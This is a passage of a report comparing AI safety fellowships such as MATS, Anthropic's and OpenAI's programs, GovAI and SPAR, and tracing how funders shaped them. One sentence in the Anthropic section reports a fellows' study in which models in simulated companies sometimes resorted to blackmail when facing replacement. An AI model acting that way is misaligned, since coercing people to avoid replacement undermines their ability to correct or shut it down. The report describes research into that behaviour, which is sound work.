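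Any such study would also have to account for cost. A year at MATS with housing and a large compute budget ought to achieve more than nine weeks at Pivotal, but a funder would want to know whether it achieves more than the same money spent on several Pivotal places. Thomas-Walters found only one program among the 17 that had published its full cost per result.

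## How was the format changed for companies, policy, part-time study and non-research work?

The programs compared so far train people to do research full-time, and most bring the cohort together in one city. Other organizations have changed that format. Anthropic and OpenAI use it to research their own priorities and pay two or three times as much as MATS. Policy programs run it close to governments. SPAR and MARS made it part-time and mostly remote so they could take many more people, and the Generator Residency trains people to run projects instead of doing research. MATS has also been changing, and its newest program replaces mentors with occasional advisors.

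| Program | Length | Pay | Place | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, January 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 and housing | Berkeley or London | Research plan and symposium presentation |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615 a week | Shared office or remote | Public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | 21 weeks | Reportedly $3,850 a week | Berkeley or remote | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
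| GovAI London, January 2027 | 12 weeks | £12,000 | London | Report, article or applied project |
| GovAI Washington, January 2027 | 12 weeks | $21,000 | Washington | Research project |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Part-time | Unpaid | Remote | Varies by project |
| Generator Residency, June 2026 | 11 weeks | Stipend, no figure | Berkeley | A working project |
| MATS Residency, early 2027 | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Berkeley, London or Washington | A body of reviewable work |

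### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began with a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time for six months from March 2025. Mentors from the company would lead the projects, and Anthropic hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It mainly wanted mid-career technical people who did not know how to get into AI safety. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, which gave it some evidence that such people could do useful work.

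The program has since become shorter. In August 2025, Anthropic advertised a program of about two months with a possible extension of four more, very similar to MATS's short main program and longer extension. It now offers four months, also extendable. Mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them, as in MATS's megastream. The mentors Anthropic listed for its 2026 cohorts included Ethan Perez, who has also mentored at MATS, and Nina Panickssery, a former MATS fellow.

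Anthropic pays its fellows much more than MATS does. It offered its mid-2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, and for January 2027 it advertised $4,615 to economics and policy fellows, nearly three times the $1,600 that MATS pays. Four months at that rate comes to about $80,000. MATS also provides housing, but a room in Berkeley costs far less than the difference in pay. High pay makes sense for a program that wants people to leave established careers, since an engineer with a family and a mortgage may not be able to live on what MATS pays.

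Anthropic raised weekly pay for its fellows in Britain from £2,310 to £3,440, a larger percentage increase than its fellows in the United States got. At $1.30 to the pound, fellows in Britain used to earn about a fifth less than those in the United States, and that gap has almost disappeared.

Anthropic leaves much of the administration to Constellation, which manages applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley office where many fellows have worked. Fellows can also work remotely, but only from the United States, Britain or Canada, and they must already have the right to work there. This excludes some people whom MATS could bring to Berkeley on a J-1 visa.

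Anthropic does not employ the fellows, and they mostly use open-source models and the public interfaces open to any customer. Outsiders can therefore check and extend much of their work, although fellows have less opportunity to study how the company trains its models. In one project, fellows found that a language model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, through number sequences that seem unrelated to it. In another, they built agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts.

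More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. It previously reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. Output may not have declined, because the earlier figure counted papers produced rather than work published, and the newest fellows have had less time to publish.

Anthropic's program also no longer covers only safety. In spring 2026, Anthropic said it was expanding the fellowship "across teams" because of its success. It added tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, where one suggested project was to build a simulator for AI chip workloads. Both tracks were still on offer for January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Such work could support safety research, but it could also help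 the company build more capable models, so not every Anthropic fellow should count as an addition to AI safety.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, the same dates as Constellation's Astra Fellowship. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and OpenAI directed applicants' questions to a Constellation email address. Constellation therefore seems to provide much of the program other than the mentoring, as it does for Anthropic.

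OpenAI's mentors are its own staff. Its announcement did not state the stipend, but Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, a news summary, reports $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. Anthropic was offering the same amounts at the time.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker published an investigation saying that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI must have designed the fellowship before then, but it may have timed the announcement in response to the article. The fellows are no substitute for those teams, because they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems and can't, for example, examine how an unreleased model behaves inside the company.

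### When the mentor's employer may also hire the fellow

Anthropic openly uses its fellowship to recruit, and looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job at the company. It doesn't guarantee fellows an offer, but between 25% and 50% of those in previous cohorts received one.

This arrangement lets Anthropic see four months of a candidate's research before deciding whether to hire them, which is valuable because coding tests predict little about how well people do research. It also gives the fellow a realistic chance at the kind of job that MATS's 2024 extension fellows found so hard to get.

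In Anthropic's fellowship, the mentor best placed to help a fellow is also assessing them as a job candidate. Early MATS fellows hid difficulties from their mentors even when only an extension was at stake. An Anthropic fellow may have a career at stake, and so is probably more tempted to hide a failing experiment.

Fellows may also hesitate to choose research that would embarrass the company. Anthropic has published some unflattering results from the program. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail when they faced replacement. This is good evidence that fellows can report bad news about AI models, but weaker evidence that they could criticize the company's own decisions, since Anthropic's mentors propose the projects and the research has to fit Anthropic's priorities.

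MATS doesn't avoid these conflicts entirely, because many of its mentors work for the same companies, and some of them make up its "Anthropic Stream". But MATS itself pays the stipend, provides the desk and arranges the extension, so a fellow who disappoints a mentor from Anthropic may lose a good reference but still has the support of an organization whose main purpose is to help fellows.

### GovAI and other policy programs

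GovAI's fellowship looks much like MATS, with three months of full-time work, a supervisor, research managers and an office. But GovAI was already planning to take applications for a fellowship in spring 2021, before MATS existed.

The main difference is that fellows on GovAI's research track in London choose their own topic. They spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, and GovAI pairs each of them with a supervisor from its staff or network. They might write a journal article or an op-ed, depending on whom they want to reach. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for 12 weeks, the same £1,000 a week as ERA. It also covers weekday lunches and helps with travel, but doesn't list housing.

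Letting fellows choose their own projects is probably easier in policy than in technical research, where a project often depends on a mentor's code and methods. A former civil servant writing about the regulation of AI companies mainly needs criticism and introductions, and may know more than the supervisor about how a ministry works.

GovAI also has an applied track in London, with the same dates and pay, for people who don't want to do traditional research. GovAI and its partners propose the projects, as mentors do at Anthropic. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* names the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, among the partners that proposed work in summer 2026. The partner gets three months of help with something it needs, and the fellow gets experience that writing a research paper would not provide. Past fellows have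 organized events, written memos for policies under development and designed training for policymakers.

GovAI pays its Washington fellows $21,000 for three months, or $1,750 a week. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States, whereas GovAI can sponsor temporary visas for London. GovAI may also arrange part-time places for government staff and researchers at Washington think tanks, who are better suited to a program meant to influence governments than to one meant to bring newcomers into a field.

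GovAI's London program is larger than its DC program. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lets its fellows spend three months in Washington, in London or at home, but everyone attends the first two weeks in Washington. This gives fellows who then go home a chance to meet people, which is much of the value of a fellowship in Washington. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 for those based in either city. An ordinary fellow in Washington gets $21,000, the same as at GovAI.

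Other policy programs place people in government. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, places people with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The host office decides most of what they work on, and the result may be a briefing that nobody outside the office reads. Such placements keep little of the MATS design beyond the outside funding and the selected cohort.

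### How SPAR and MARS take more people

SPAR keeps the central part of MATS's design, the match between a newcomer and a particular mentor, and removes most of what costs money. Participants don't move to Berkeley or give up their jobs, so SPAR doesn't need to house them, replace their income or give each of them a desk.

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. If each took three people, that would make about 410 participants, compared with 87 fellows in MATS's winter 2026 cohort. Paying 410 people the current MATS stipend would cost almost $8 million a round, before housing or compute.

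Running the program remotely also makes it easier to find mentors. SPAR's came from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), the UK's AI Security Institute, several universities and many smaller organizations. The remote format also brings in mentors from continental Europe, who are mostly absent from the in-person programs. One worked at the French Center for AI Safety. A RAND researcher took part in a personal capacity, without RAND endorsing the project. Some mentors listed MATS as their affiliation. SPAR has many small, well-defined projects, which people fairly new to research can supervise. For example, one mentor offered a project exploring four rounds of data from a survey of AI experts.

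If SPAR's 410 participants each work ten hours a week for 12 weeks, they put in about 49,000 hours in total, roughly as much as 100 full-time MATS fellows over the same period. SPAR's larger numbers therefore don't mean that it produces more research. Each participant works about a quarter of a full-time fellow's hours and perhaps gets less of the mentor's attention. The format is good for letting hundreds of people find out whether they like the work, but it makes an ambitious paper harder to finish.

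SPAR participants work on a project they chose rather than taking a standard course, which is an advantage over the part-time online training that MATS abandoned. But students with exams or employees with deadlines can easily fall behind on an unpaid project.

MARS, a mentoring program organized from Cambridge, keeps a little more of the in-person format. Participants start with a short stay there, then continue part-time and online. This lets teammates get to know one another for much less than it would cost to house them for three months. The program still excludes people who can't travel, and like SPAR, it is hard for anyone who needs every spare hour for paid work.

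### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency for people who would rather run things than do research, because they think AI safety organizations find such people especially hard to hire. They planned to host 15 to 30 residents at Constellation's Berkeley office from 15 June to 28 August 2026.

The program is structured much like a research fellowship. Residents spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining their project pitches. They then carry out a project, alone or in a group, with advice from people who have run organizations or programs. Seminars continue throughout, and some residents can stay for another three months with a stipend and housing. The organizers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within a year of the program's end.

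The residency changed the type of project. Instead of a paper, a resident might produce a conference, a recruitment system for several small organizations or a fund that pays for other people's computing. The residency therefore gives each project a budget, and a project can continue after the residency as a new organization or as part of an existing one. Research mentors usually judge whether a result is correct and interesting, while the test for these projects is whether anybody uses them, which may take much longer than 11 weeks to find out.

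At least two projects started by fellows have survived so far, and both are training programs. Larkin lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy.

### MATS's new tracks for founders and biosecurity

MATS opened its own founding and field-building track in autumn 2026, a few months after the Generator Residency. Applicants fill in the usual form and then apply to individual streams. Fellows get the same ten weeks and can apply for the same extension. Their mentors are founders, investors and directors of other programs.

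Time with these mentors varies more than in the research streams. One mentor, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, offers at least two half-hour meetings a week. The partners of Halcyon, an investment firm, let fellows message them at any time but schedule 45 minutes every other week, less than half of the weekly hour MATS has asked of research mentors since 2022. This schedule may be enough for an experienced founder, but a newcomer could spend most of a ten-week program on the wrong idea.

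Some fellows also work on what the mentor's organization needs. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, wanted people to run events and post daily updates, as its own staff do. Halcyon gives its founders full freedom, but its priority for generalists was to go through thousands of people in its database and match them with companies it has invested in. MATS describes the track as a way to launch new AI safety initiatives, but that doesn't fit the matching work very well, which resembles a placement at a recruitment firm. Halcyon asks for at least five years' relevant experience.

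The biosecurity track, which opened at the same time, still prepares fellows for research careers but changes the kind of research they do. MATS launched it because it thinks existing defenses can't adapt as fast as AI is making dangerous biological work easier. It wants projects that could make a difference within 6 to 12 months. Some fellows analyze genetic data for signs of new pathogens, while others may work on protective equipment or air filtration, where the result is often a physical object. Such work is a considerable change for MATS, whose main program was designed for people working on laptops.

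Publication is also more complicated in biosecurity, because someone could misuse a paper that explains how to get past a safety check on DNA orders. MATS agrees publication rules with biosecurity fellows early in the program, and one host, Fourth Eon, requires fellows to sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their work for review before publishing. These precautions are sensible, but they could leave a fellow with good work that future employers can't read. Counting papers will therefore understate what this track achieves.

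### A residency without mentors

In August 2026, MATS announced a residency for researchers with a substantial body of work. Residents pursue their own research for 6 to 24 months. MATS offers them $155,000 to $285,000 a year, benefits, up to $25,000 toward relocation and as much compute as the research needs, according to its *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in the MATS office of their choice, in Berkeley, London or Washington.

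The residency salary is much higher than anything MATS pays its fellows. A fellow on the extension gets $7,680 a month, or about $100,000 a year if a month means four weeks, as it does in the main program. The lowest residency salary is about 50% higher than that.

MATS has divided the residency into three tracks, described in its *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. Bridge is for established people moving into AI safety, such as a professor on sabbatical or a cybersecurity expert, and includes help finding a job. MATS also suggests Bridge to former fellows who are temporarily unable to join a leading AI company. Anchor gives people already in the field up to two years as something like a staff researcher. Incubation is for people starting a new line of research or an organization. They must submit a 90-day plan that includes the conditions under which they would stop or change direction.

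The residency has no mentor who supervises the work from week to week and no cohort that starts and finishes together, both of which were central to the original MATS design. Advisors give their opinions mainly at admission and at formal reviews, and residents decide when to ask for help in between.

The residency still divides time into blocks of about 12 weeks, the length of a MATS fellowship, and residents submit evidence of their progress at the end of each. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, a panel of staff and advisors reviews both the work and the resident's account of it before MATS decides what support to continue. Fellows face a similar review before an extension, but residents can go through it up to eight times over two years. Residents also still have research managers and catered lunches and dinners.

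Independence suits people who have already shown they can direct research, but it would be a poor substitute for mentoring in the main program, where many fellows are still learning to choose a problem. The residency is also expensive. MATS plans to admit up to 30 residents a year, and paying 30 people for a full year would cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million. Even at the bottom of that range, one resident's annual salary would cover 12-week stipends for eight fellows. The first residents start in early 2027, so nobody will know for some time whether one experienced researcher achieves more with that money than eight newcomers.

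## Did funders drive the copying?

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) funded the first MATS trial and pays for most of the program. It has also supported many similar programs, including Pivotal, ERA, PIBBSS, LASR Labs and Astra, so it is the most obvious possible source of coercive pressure to copy MATS. It seems to have done more to help existing programs grow than to get new ones to adopt the format. Its public calls for proposals don't ask for programs like MATS, and most of its known grants to other fellowships came after those fellowships had started.

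### What would funder pressure look like?

The clearest sign that funders drove the copying would be a call for proposals that sets the length, pay or mentoring arrangements of the programs a funder will support. A funder could also write such terms into an individual grant. If money arrived before a program began, the funder may have helped create it. If a program changed its design shortly before asking for more money, it may have been trying to please the funder.

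Calls for proposals and the dates of most grants are public, but grant agreements and grantmakers' advice to applicants on how to strengthen a proposal are usually private. Public documents can therefore show that a funder didn't openly prescribe a format, but they can't rule out private advice.

A funder can also help the MATS model spread without causing anyone to copy it. If the founders of a program have already decided on mentors, stipends and an office, a grant makes their plan affordable and lets them take twenty people instead of five. Or founders may try many designs, and the funder may renew grants only for programs that resemble MATS. The surviving programs would then look alike even if none of their founders had MATS in mind.

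### The grants to MATS

Open Philanthropy gave about $7.2 million for the first four MATS cohorts. The money went to MATS's partners BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture, an AI company in London.

| Awarded | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | First cohort (the trial) | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | BERI | Second cohort, summer 2022 | $1,008,127 |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | London extension of the second cohort | $457,380 |
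| November 2022 | BERI | Third cohort, winter 2022–23 | $2,047,268 |
| About November 2022 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | $1,538,000 |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | London extension of the third cohort | $245,000 |
| June 2023 | BERI | Fourth cohort, summer 2023 | $428,942 |
| About June 2023 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | $1,240,840 |
| Total | | | $7,160,557 |

When Open Philanthropy made the first grant, it described a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. The money arrived in the same season as the trial, so Open Philanthropy helped create MATS, but it probably didn't design the program. When it announced its support for the second cohort, it called MATS an "educational seminar and independent research program". The same phrase appears in Manifund's *MATS Funding*, a page on which MATS asked small donors for money, so Open Philanthropy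 seems to have been repeating MATS's description of itself.

Funders are more likely to have influenced the London extension, because Open Philanthropy paid for it separately. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a second grant for the same purpose. But the organizers had planned from the start to keep funding some participants after the main program, so they may well have asked for the money.

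Open Philanthropy's support, including the London extensions, rose from about $1.5 million for the second cohort to $3.8 million for the third, when it made its largest award of the period to BERI and also began paying AI Safety Support. Support then fell to $1.7 million for the fourth cohort, even though that cohort was slightly larger. Open Philanthropy gave BERI about a fifth of the previous amount for that cohort, and provided most of the money through three grants to AI Safety Support. MATS may have had savings or other donors to fill the gap. When money was short again the following winter, MATS cut stipends but kept the mentors, office and housing.

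The grants soon grew again. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $2.6 million for MATS and AI Safety Support another $732,631 for that winter's cohort. For the next two cohorts, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.4 million in May 2024. Its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.4 million in June, by which time MATS could receive money directly.

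Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists two smaller awards from that year for particular parts of the program. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* lists $709,567 to let up to ten mentors and fellows continue their research. *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000 for the research costs of the winter 2024–25 cohort. The 2024 awards came to about $7.1 million in total, roughly as much as the first four cohorts had received together. In 2025, Open Philanthropy reported two grants for the same winter cohort's research costs. They total $2.3 million, which may include the $660,000.

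### How much does MATS depend on one funder?

MATS publishes the donations it has received since it became independent. In 2025 it received about $20.9 million in cash donations, of which $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Their share in 2024 was 65%, but another 24% came from BERI, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy to support MATS. If BERI was passing on that money, the true share was close to 90%.

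Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so MATS accounted for only about 2% of its giving. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding MATS, MATS would have to replace nearly all its income, while Coefficient Giving's own work would change little. This gives Coefficient Giving a great deal of potential influence over MATS, whether or not it uses it.

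Other donors have contributed much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes advice from outside recommenders, gave MATS $289,000 in 2025. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $584,000 in December 2024. AI companies have given credits for using their models, including an estimated $120,000 from OpenAI, $100,000 from Google and $35,000 from Anthropic.

Nathan Labenz, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, explained his support for MATS in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. While researching grants, he had heard many people praise MATS as a route into the field. He has also personally donated to MATS and accepts its sponsorship for his podcast, so he is not a neutral judge. His account suggests that this smaller funder was responding to a reputation MATS already had.

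MATS has tried to attract more small donors. On Manifund, Kidd reported that their gifts had paid for about 11 additional fellows. The first 8.5, in winter 2023–24, cost about $22,400 each. Kidd said that having several funders lets MATS run larger programs and support more varied research. Other donors may value research that Coefficient Giving doesn't, so there would be good reason to diversify even if Coefficient Giving never interfered.

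### Did the money come before the programs?

For most of the older programs, the known grants from Open Philanthropy came too late to have caused the launch.

| Program | First round | Earliest known Open Philanthropy support | Later grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | Summer 2021, as CHERI | May 2023, $286,500 | $395,608 in March 2024; £686,000 in November 2024 |
| ERA | Summer 2021, as CERI | April 2024 | £1,876,458 in 2025 |
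| PIBBSS | Summer 2022 | March 2023 | $1,686,290 in May 2025 |
| LASR Labs | By 2023, as AI Safety Hub Labs | £230,010, undated | None known |
| Astra | January 2024 | By March 2025 | None known |

Pivotal is the clearest case. It had been running for almost two years when Open Philanthropy gave it two grants for its summer fellowship, and the announcement mentions no earlier support. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* records the funding for its first London fellowship, and *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* records the larger grant that followed. Open Philanthropy therefore helped an existing program expand and move.

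The dates for ERA and PIBBSS are less certain. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* reproduces the funder's description of the 2025 grant, which paid for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance. That grant followed support in April 2024. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* refers to one earlier round of support, in March 2023. Open Philanthropy's announcements often mention only one previous grant, so either program could have received money before these dates. ERA could also have received money under its old name.

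LASR Labs had probably started before its grant too, since Open Philanthropy gave the money, worth about $289,000, under the program's newer name.

Astra is the most important case because it is the program most likely to have borrowed from MATS, but its funding is also the hardest to date. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) groups Astra with MATS, LASR Labs and ERA as "research mentorship programs that we fund", but doesn't say when Astra's funding began. If Constellation had the money before it announced the fellowship in autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy may have encouraged it to build something like MATS.

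The grant totals may also be too low. Berger wrote that the public database generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy advises other donors to give. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

New programs still needed funding for their first cohorts, and CHERI's came from the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2021, one of the fund's managers expressed hope that others would replicate CHERI's program. This is evidence that a funder encouraged imitation, but not imitation of MATS, which did not yet exist.

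### What do the open calls ask for?

In 2024, Open Philanthropy launched one call for proposals for building up the AI safety field and another for AI governance. MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA, PIBBSS and SPAR were all running by the end of spring 2024, so the calls can't explain their original designs. The calls could have influenced later changes and newer programs.

The first call is Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The funder defines transformative AI as AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The call lists MATS as one of three training programs Coefficient Giving has funded, alongside BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's bootcamps, which have quite different formats. It invites applications for fellowships, internships, residencies, visitor programs, courses and bootcamps,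 and doesn't set a length, stipend or number of mentors. Projects can be full-time or part-time, and individuals can apply.

A founder who followed Coefficient Giving's advice closely would be more likely to change the subject or format than to copy MATS, though a founder might still take the mention of MATS as a hint. Coefficient Giving says it would be excited to fund new programs in technical alignment, the subject in which MATS began, but adds that other areas may be "relatively neglected" and suggests information security and the governance of computing power. Of its three hypothetical training programs, only a summer fellowship that mixes technical and policy work looks much like MATS. The other two are a two-week interpretability bootcamp and an online security course for software engineers.

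The call has also attracted much smaller projects. Through it, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Hungary $22,450, about the cost of one additional MATS fellow, for seminars, career advice and support for fellowships that local groups run.

The AI governance call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, leaves the format just as open. The funder gives eight examples of training work it could support. Four are fellowships, including those at GovAI and IAPS, and the others include an online course and a program for visiting researchers. MATS is not on the list. Applicants need only a solid record in the area or a convincing argument that their program would help reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

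Open Philanthropy's funding terms for new projects may push programs toward similar choices, even though the call doesn't prescribe a design. In AI governance, it usually funds a new project at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers renewal once it has more evidence of success. A program facing a review that soon has a reason to run short cohorts and count papers and job placements. A program that funded five-year doctorates would have little to report by then. But the Stanford, Cambridge and Swiss programs had all settled on short summer cohorts before Open Philanthropy published these terms, so the terms better explain why the format lasts than where it came from.

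The preferred minimum also makes very small trials harder to fund. Open Philanthropy prefers that projects below $200,000 a year go to other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund. Its own first MATS grant was just under that amount. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy also raised its bar for governance proposals because it had received more than its staff could handle. A busy grantmaker can probably assess a familiar kind of fellowship faster than an untested one, which would help programs like those it already knows.

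The fellowships Open Philanthropy ran under its own name didn't use the MATS format. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* describes support of about $1 million over five years for the doctoral studies of four machine learning researchers. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy committed $2.9 million to a technology policy fellowship, almost three times its main grant for that summer's MATS cohort. If it had been trying to impose a preferred design on the field in those years, there would probably be more copies of these two fellowships.

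### How MATS adapted to its funder

The best evidence that a program changed to suit a funder is about MATS itself. In February 2026, Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that MATS had survived partly because it worked out how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions and tried to build a better version of that process. MATS formed a committee of the experts the funder consulted, or would consult, and used their judgments to choose mentors. The funder liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

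Haimes worried that this meant choosing mentors according to what would attract funding. Kidd rejected that description and said that grant managers had discussed the choice of research more in the early days, but that for at least two and a half years Coefficient Giving had trusted MATS to make its own decisions. Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, had been more selective about which research they supported.

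MATS clearly paid attention to its funder's taste in research. Kidd has an interest in presenting MATS as independent of its main funder, but volunteered the story about modeling the funder's decisions, which makes MATS look less independent. The story also fits the organizers' earlier statement that the size of a cohort depended partly on how much funders liked its mentors.

The timing of the committee is less clear. Kidd said that MATS had tried to understand the funder from the beginning. But for the summer 2022 cohort, Kidd mostly picked mentors whose writing had influenced Kidd's thinking or who spent time in the same Berkeley office. Kidd found this arbitrary and later began consulting experts. MATS announced on Manifund that it had a team of expert advisers for the winter 2024–25 program. By then, Open Philanthropy had already given more than $10 million. An informal version of the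 committee may have helped win some of that money, but the formal one came too late to explain the early growth.

This process could also make other programs more like MATS, at least in their research. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had more good applicants for mentor positions than it could use, perhaps 100 to 150, and shared their names with other programs. Those programs can then recruit mentors whom the same experts have already approved, which could explain why fellows in several programs study similar problems. It doesn't explain why the programs offer stipends, shared offices and about three months of full-time work, which some offered before the committee existed.

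### Did funders choose which programs survived?

Kidd recalls that almost everyone could get a project funded in 2022. Much of the money came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. MATS never took FTX money, and Kidd told Haimes that it was one of the few field-building projects of that period to survive. He credited its approach to the funder and its careful management, which included a human resources department and a policy for keeping participants safe.

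This fits the idea that funding determined which projects survived, but it doesn't show that they survived because of their format. A project that relied on FTX could have failed whatever its format. Testing whether format mattered would require a list of the projects that closed, with their designs and the reasons they lost funding, but grant databases record only successful applications.

Concern about reputation might also lead Open Philanthropy to favor familiar programs. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, a critic of Open Philanthropy who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, claimed that Good Ventures' founder Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said projects then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had little chance to argue for exceptions. A fellowship with mentors from well-known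 organizations would pass that test more easily than most new ideas. However, the podcast's hosts called the episode one-sided, and the claim is about the funder's choices in general, with no evidence that it turned down an unusual fellowship for this reason.

Open Philanthropy has continued to pay for programs that differ from MATS. PIBBSS has moved slightly closer to the common format. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes a new program for longer research and a shift toward more concrete topics. But PIBBSS had kept its unusual subject, and Open Philanthropy still gave it $1.7 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave $244,728 that year to a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, and has funded courses and bootcamps throughout.

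Pivotal's history also counts against the idea that programs had to copy MATS to keep their funding. In November 2024 it received £686,000, more than twice its previous grant, although the new grant may have covered more cohorts. Pivotal still asked applicants for their own research proposals then, and the funder described its subject as global catastrophic risks, not just AI. Pivotal didn't move to named mentors until the following year, so it evidently didn't need the new design to win this grant, though it may have hoped the change would help with future ones.

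Funders may have had more influence on the choice of subject. Since 2024, Open Philanthropy has had separate calls for AI and for other catastrophic risks, which gives a program that covers several risks some reason to specialize. ERA narrowed its focus to AI at about this time, perhaps partly in response to the available money, and its 2025 grant was for fellowships on advanced AI.

### What the money made possible

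The MATS format is expensive, so most programs could not have copied it fully without a large donor. On Manifund, MATS estimated in 2023 that one fellow cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. At that rate, a cohort of 20 would cost $700,000. The $286,500 that CHERI received that year would have covered only eight fellows at the same rate, although its own fellowship was shorter and cheaper. A program with only a student group's budget could copy the mentoring, as SPAR did, but not the stipends and housing.

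Shared offices reduce this cost. Open Philanthropy gave LISA $1,647,005 in general support in 2025. Several fellowships share LISA's building, so one grant helps them all offer the same kind of office and community. The grant came too late to explain Pivotal's move there in 2024, but it makes staying easier. A new London fellowship can now rent desks among researchers instead of building its own community.

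These programs grew more because grants made growth affordable than because funders pressured them directly. Pivotal, ERA and PIBBSS had all chosen mentored research before their earliest known grants from Open Philanthropy, and all later received much larger sums. Funders also left PIBBSS free to keep its academic focus and Pivotal free to run its older kind of fellowship. Their choice of whom to fund probably played some part too, especially by favoring founders with the right contacts. Kidd told Haimes that MATS alumni do well at raising money for new organizations partly because leading researchers vouch for them, and such founders naturally reuse what they know.

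Evidence about Astra, the most likely case of copying, could still change this conclusion. If Constellation's grant documents showed that Open Philanthropy had suggested a fellowship modeled on MATS, the funder would have helped cause the copying. Records of rejected applications would be just as useful, because they would show whether funders had turned down founders with equally good plans but less familiar designs.

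## Did programs imitate one another, or reach the same design separately?

In 2022, when MATS was still new, Akash's *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see* called for a training program like a much bigger MATS, with more help for people forming their own views on alignment. Akash thought MATS might grow into this, but wanted other programs to "compete" with it. One reader doubted that they could, having asked a MATS organizer about starting a version at MIT. The organizer had replied that only one of the two would survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring.

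Akash replied that some programs could manage with fewer mentors than MATS, which assigned one to each participant. Akash also doubted that a single program could reach every possible mentor. Many researchers with moderate experience could already supervise a beginner, much as experienced graduate students supervise undergraduates. Different programs could also recruit different people, as PIBBSS did. More tentatively, Akash thought competition itself was good, because people tend to see one program in an area and assume the work is taken care of. Akash guessed that when three to seven teams work on a problem, at most two succeed.

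MATS's leaders were more open to imitation than the reader's story suggests. In *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem* (2022), Ryan Kidd of MATS asked for a similar program for AI governance and a "London-based MATS clone" that would use mentors at DeepMind and other organizations around the city. He advised waiting until MATS had fixed the problems in its early versions and outgrown one location, possibly by winter 2023. He asked anyone interested to contact MATS first, to coordinate and to learn from its mistakes. Kidd may have invited a London program, when another organizer had discouraged one at MIT, because it could bring in new mentors rather than compete with MATS for the same ones.

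Kidd's post shows that MATS wanted others to copy its design, but no program is known to have started in response. The organization behind LASR Labs, then called AI Safety Hub, was probably active before he wrote the post. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* mentions support from September 2022 and describes a program that matched students with mentors.

### What happened to the 15-mentor limit

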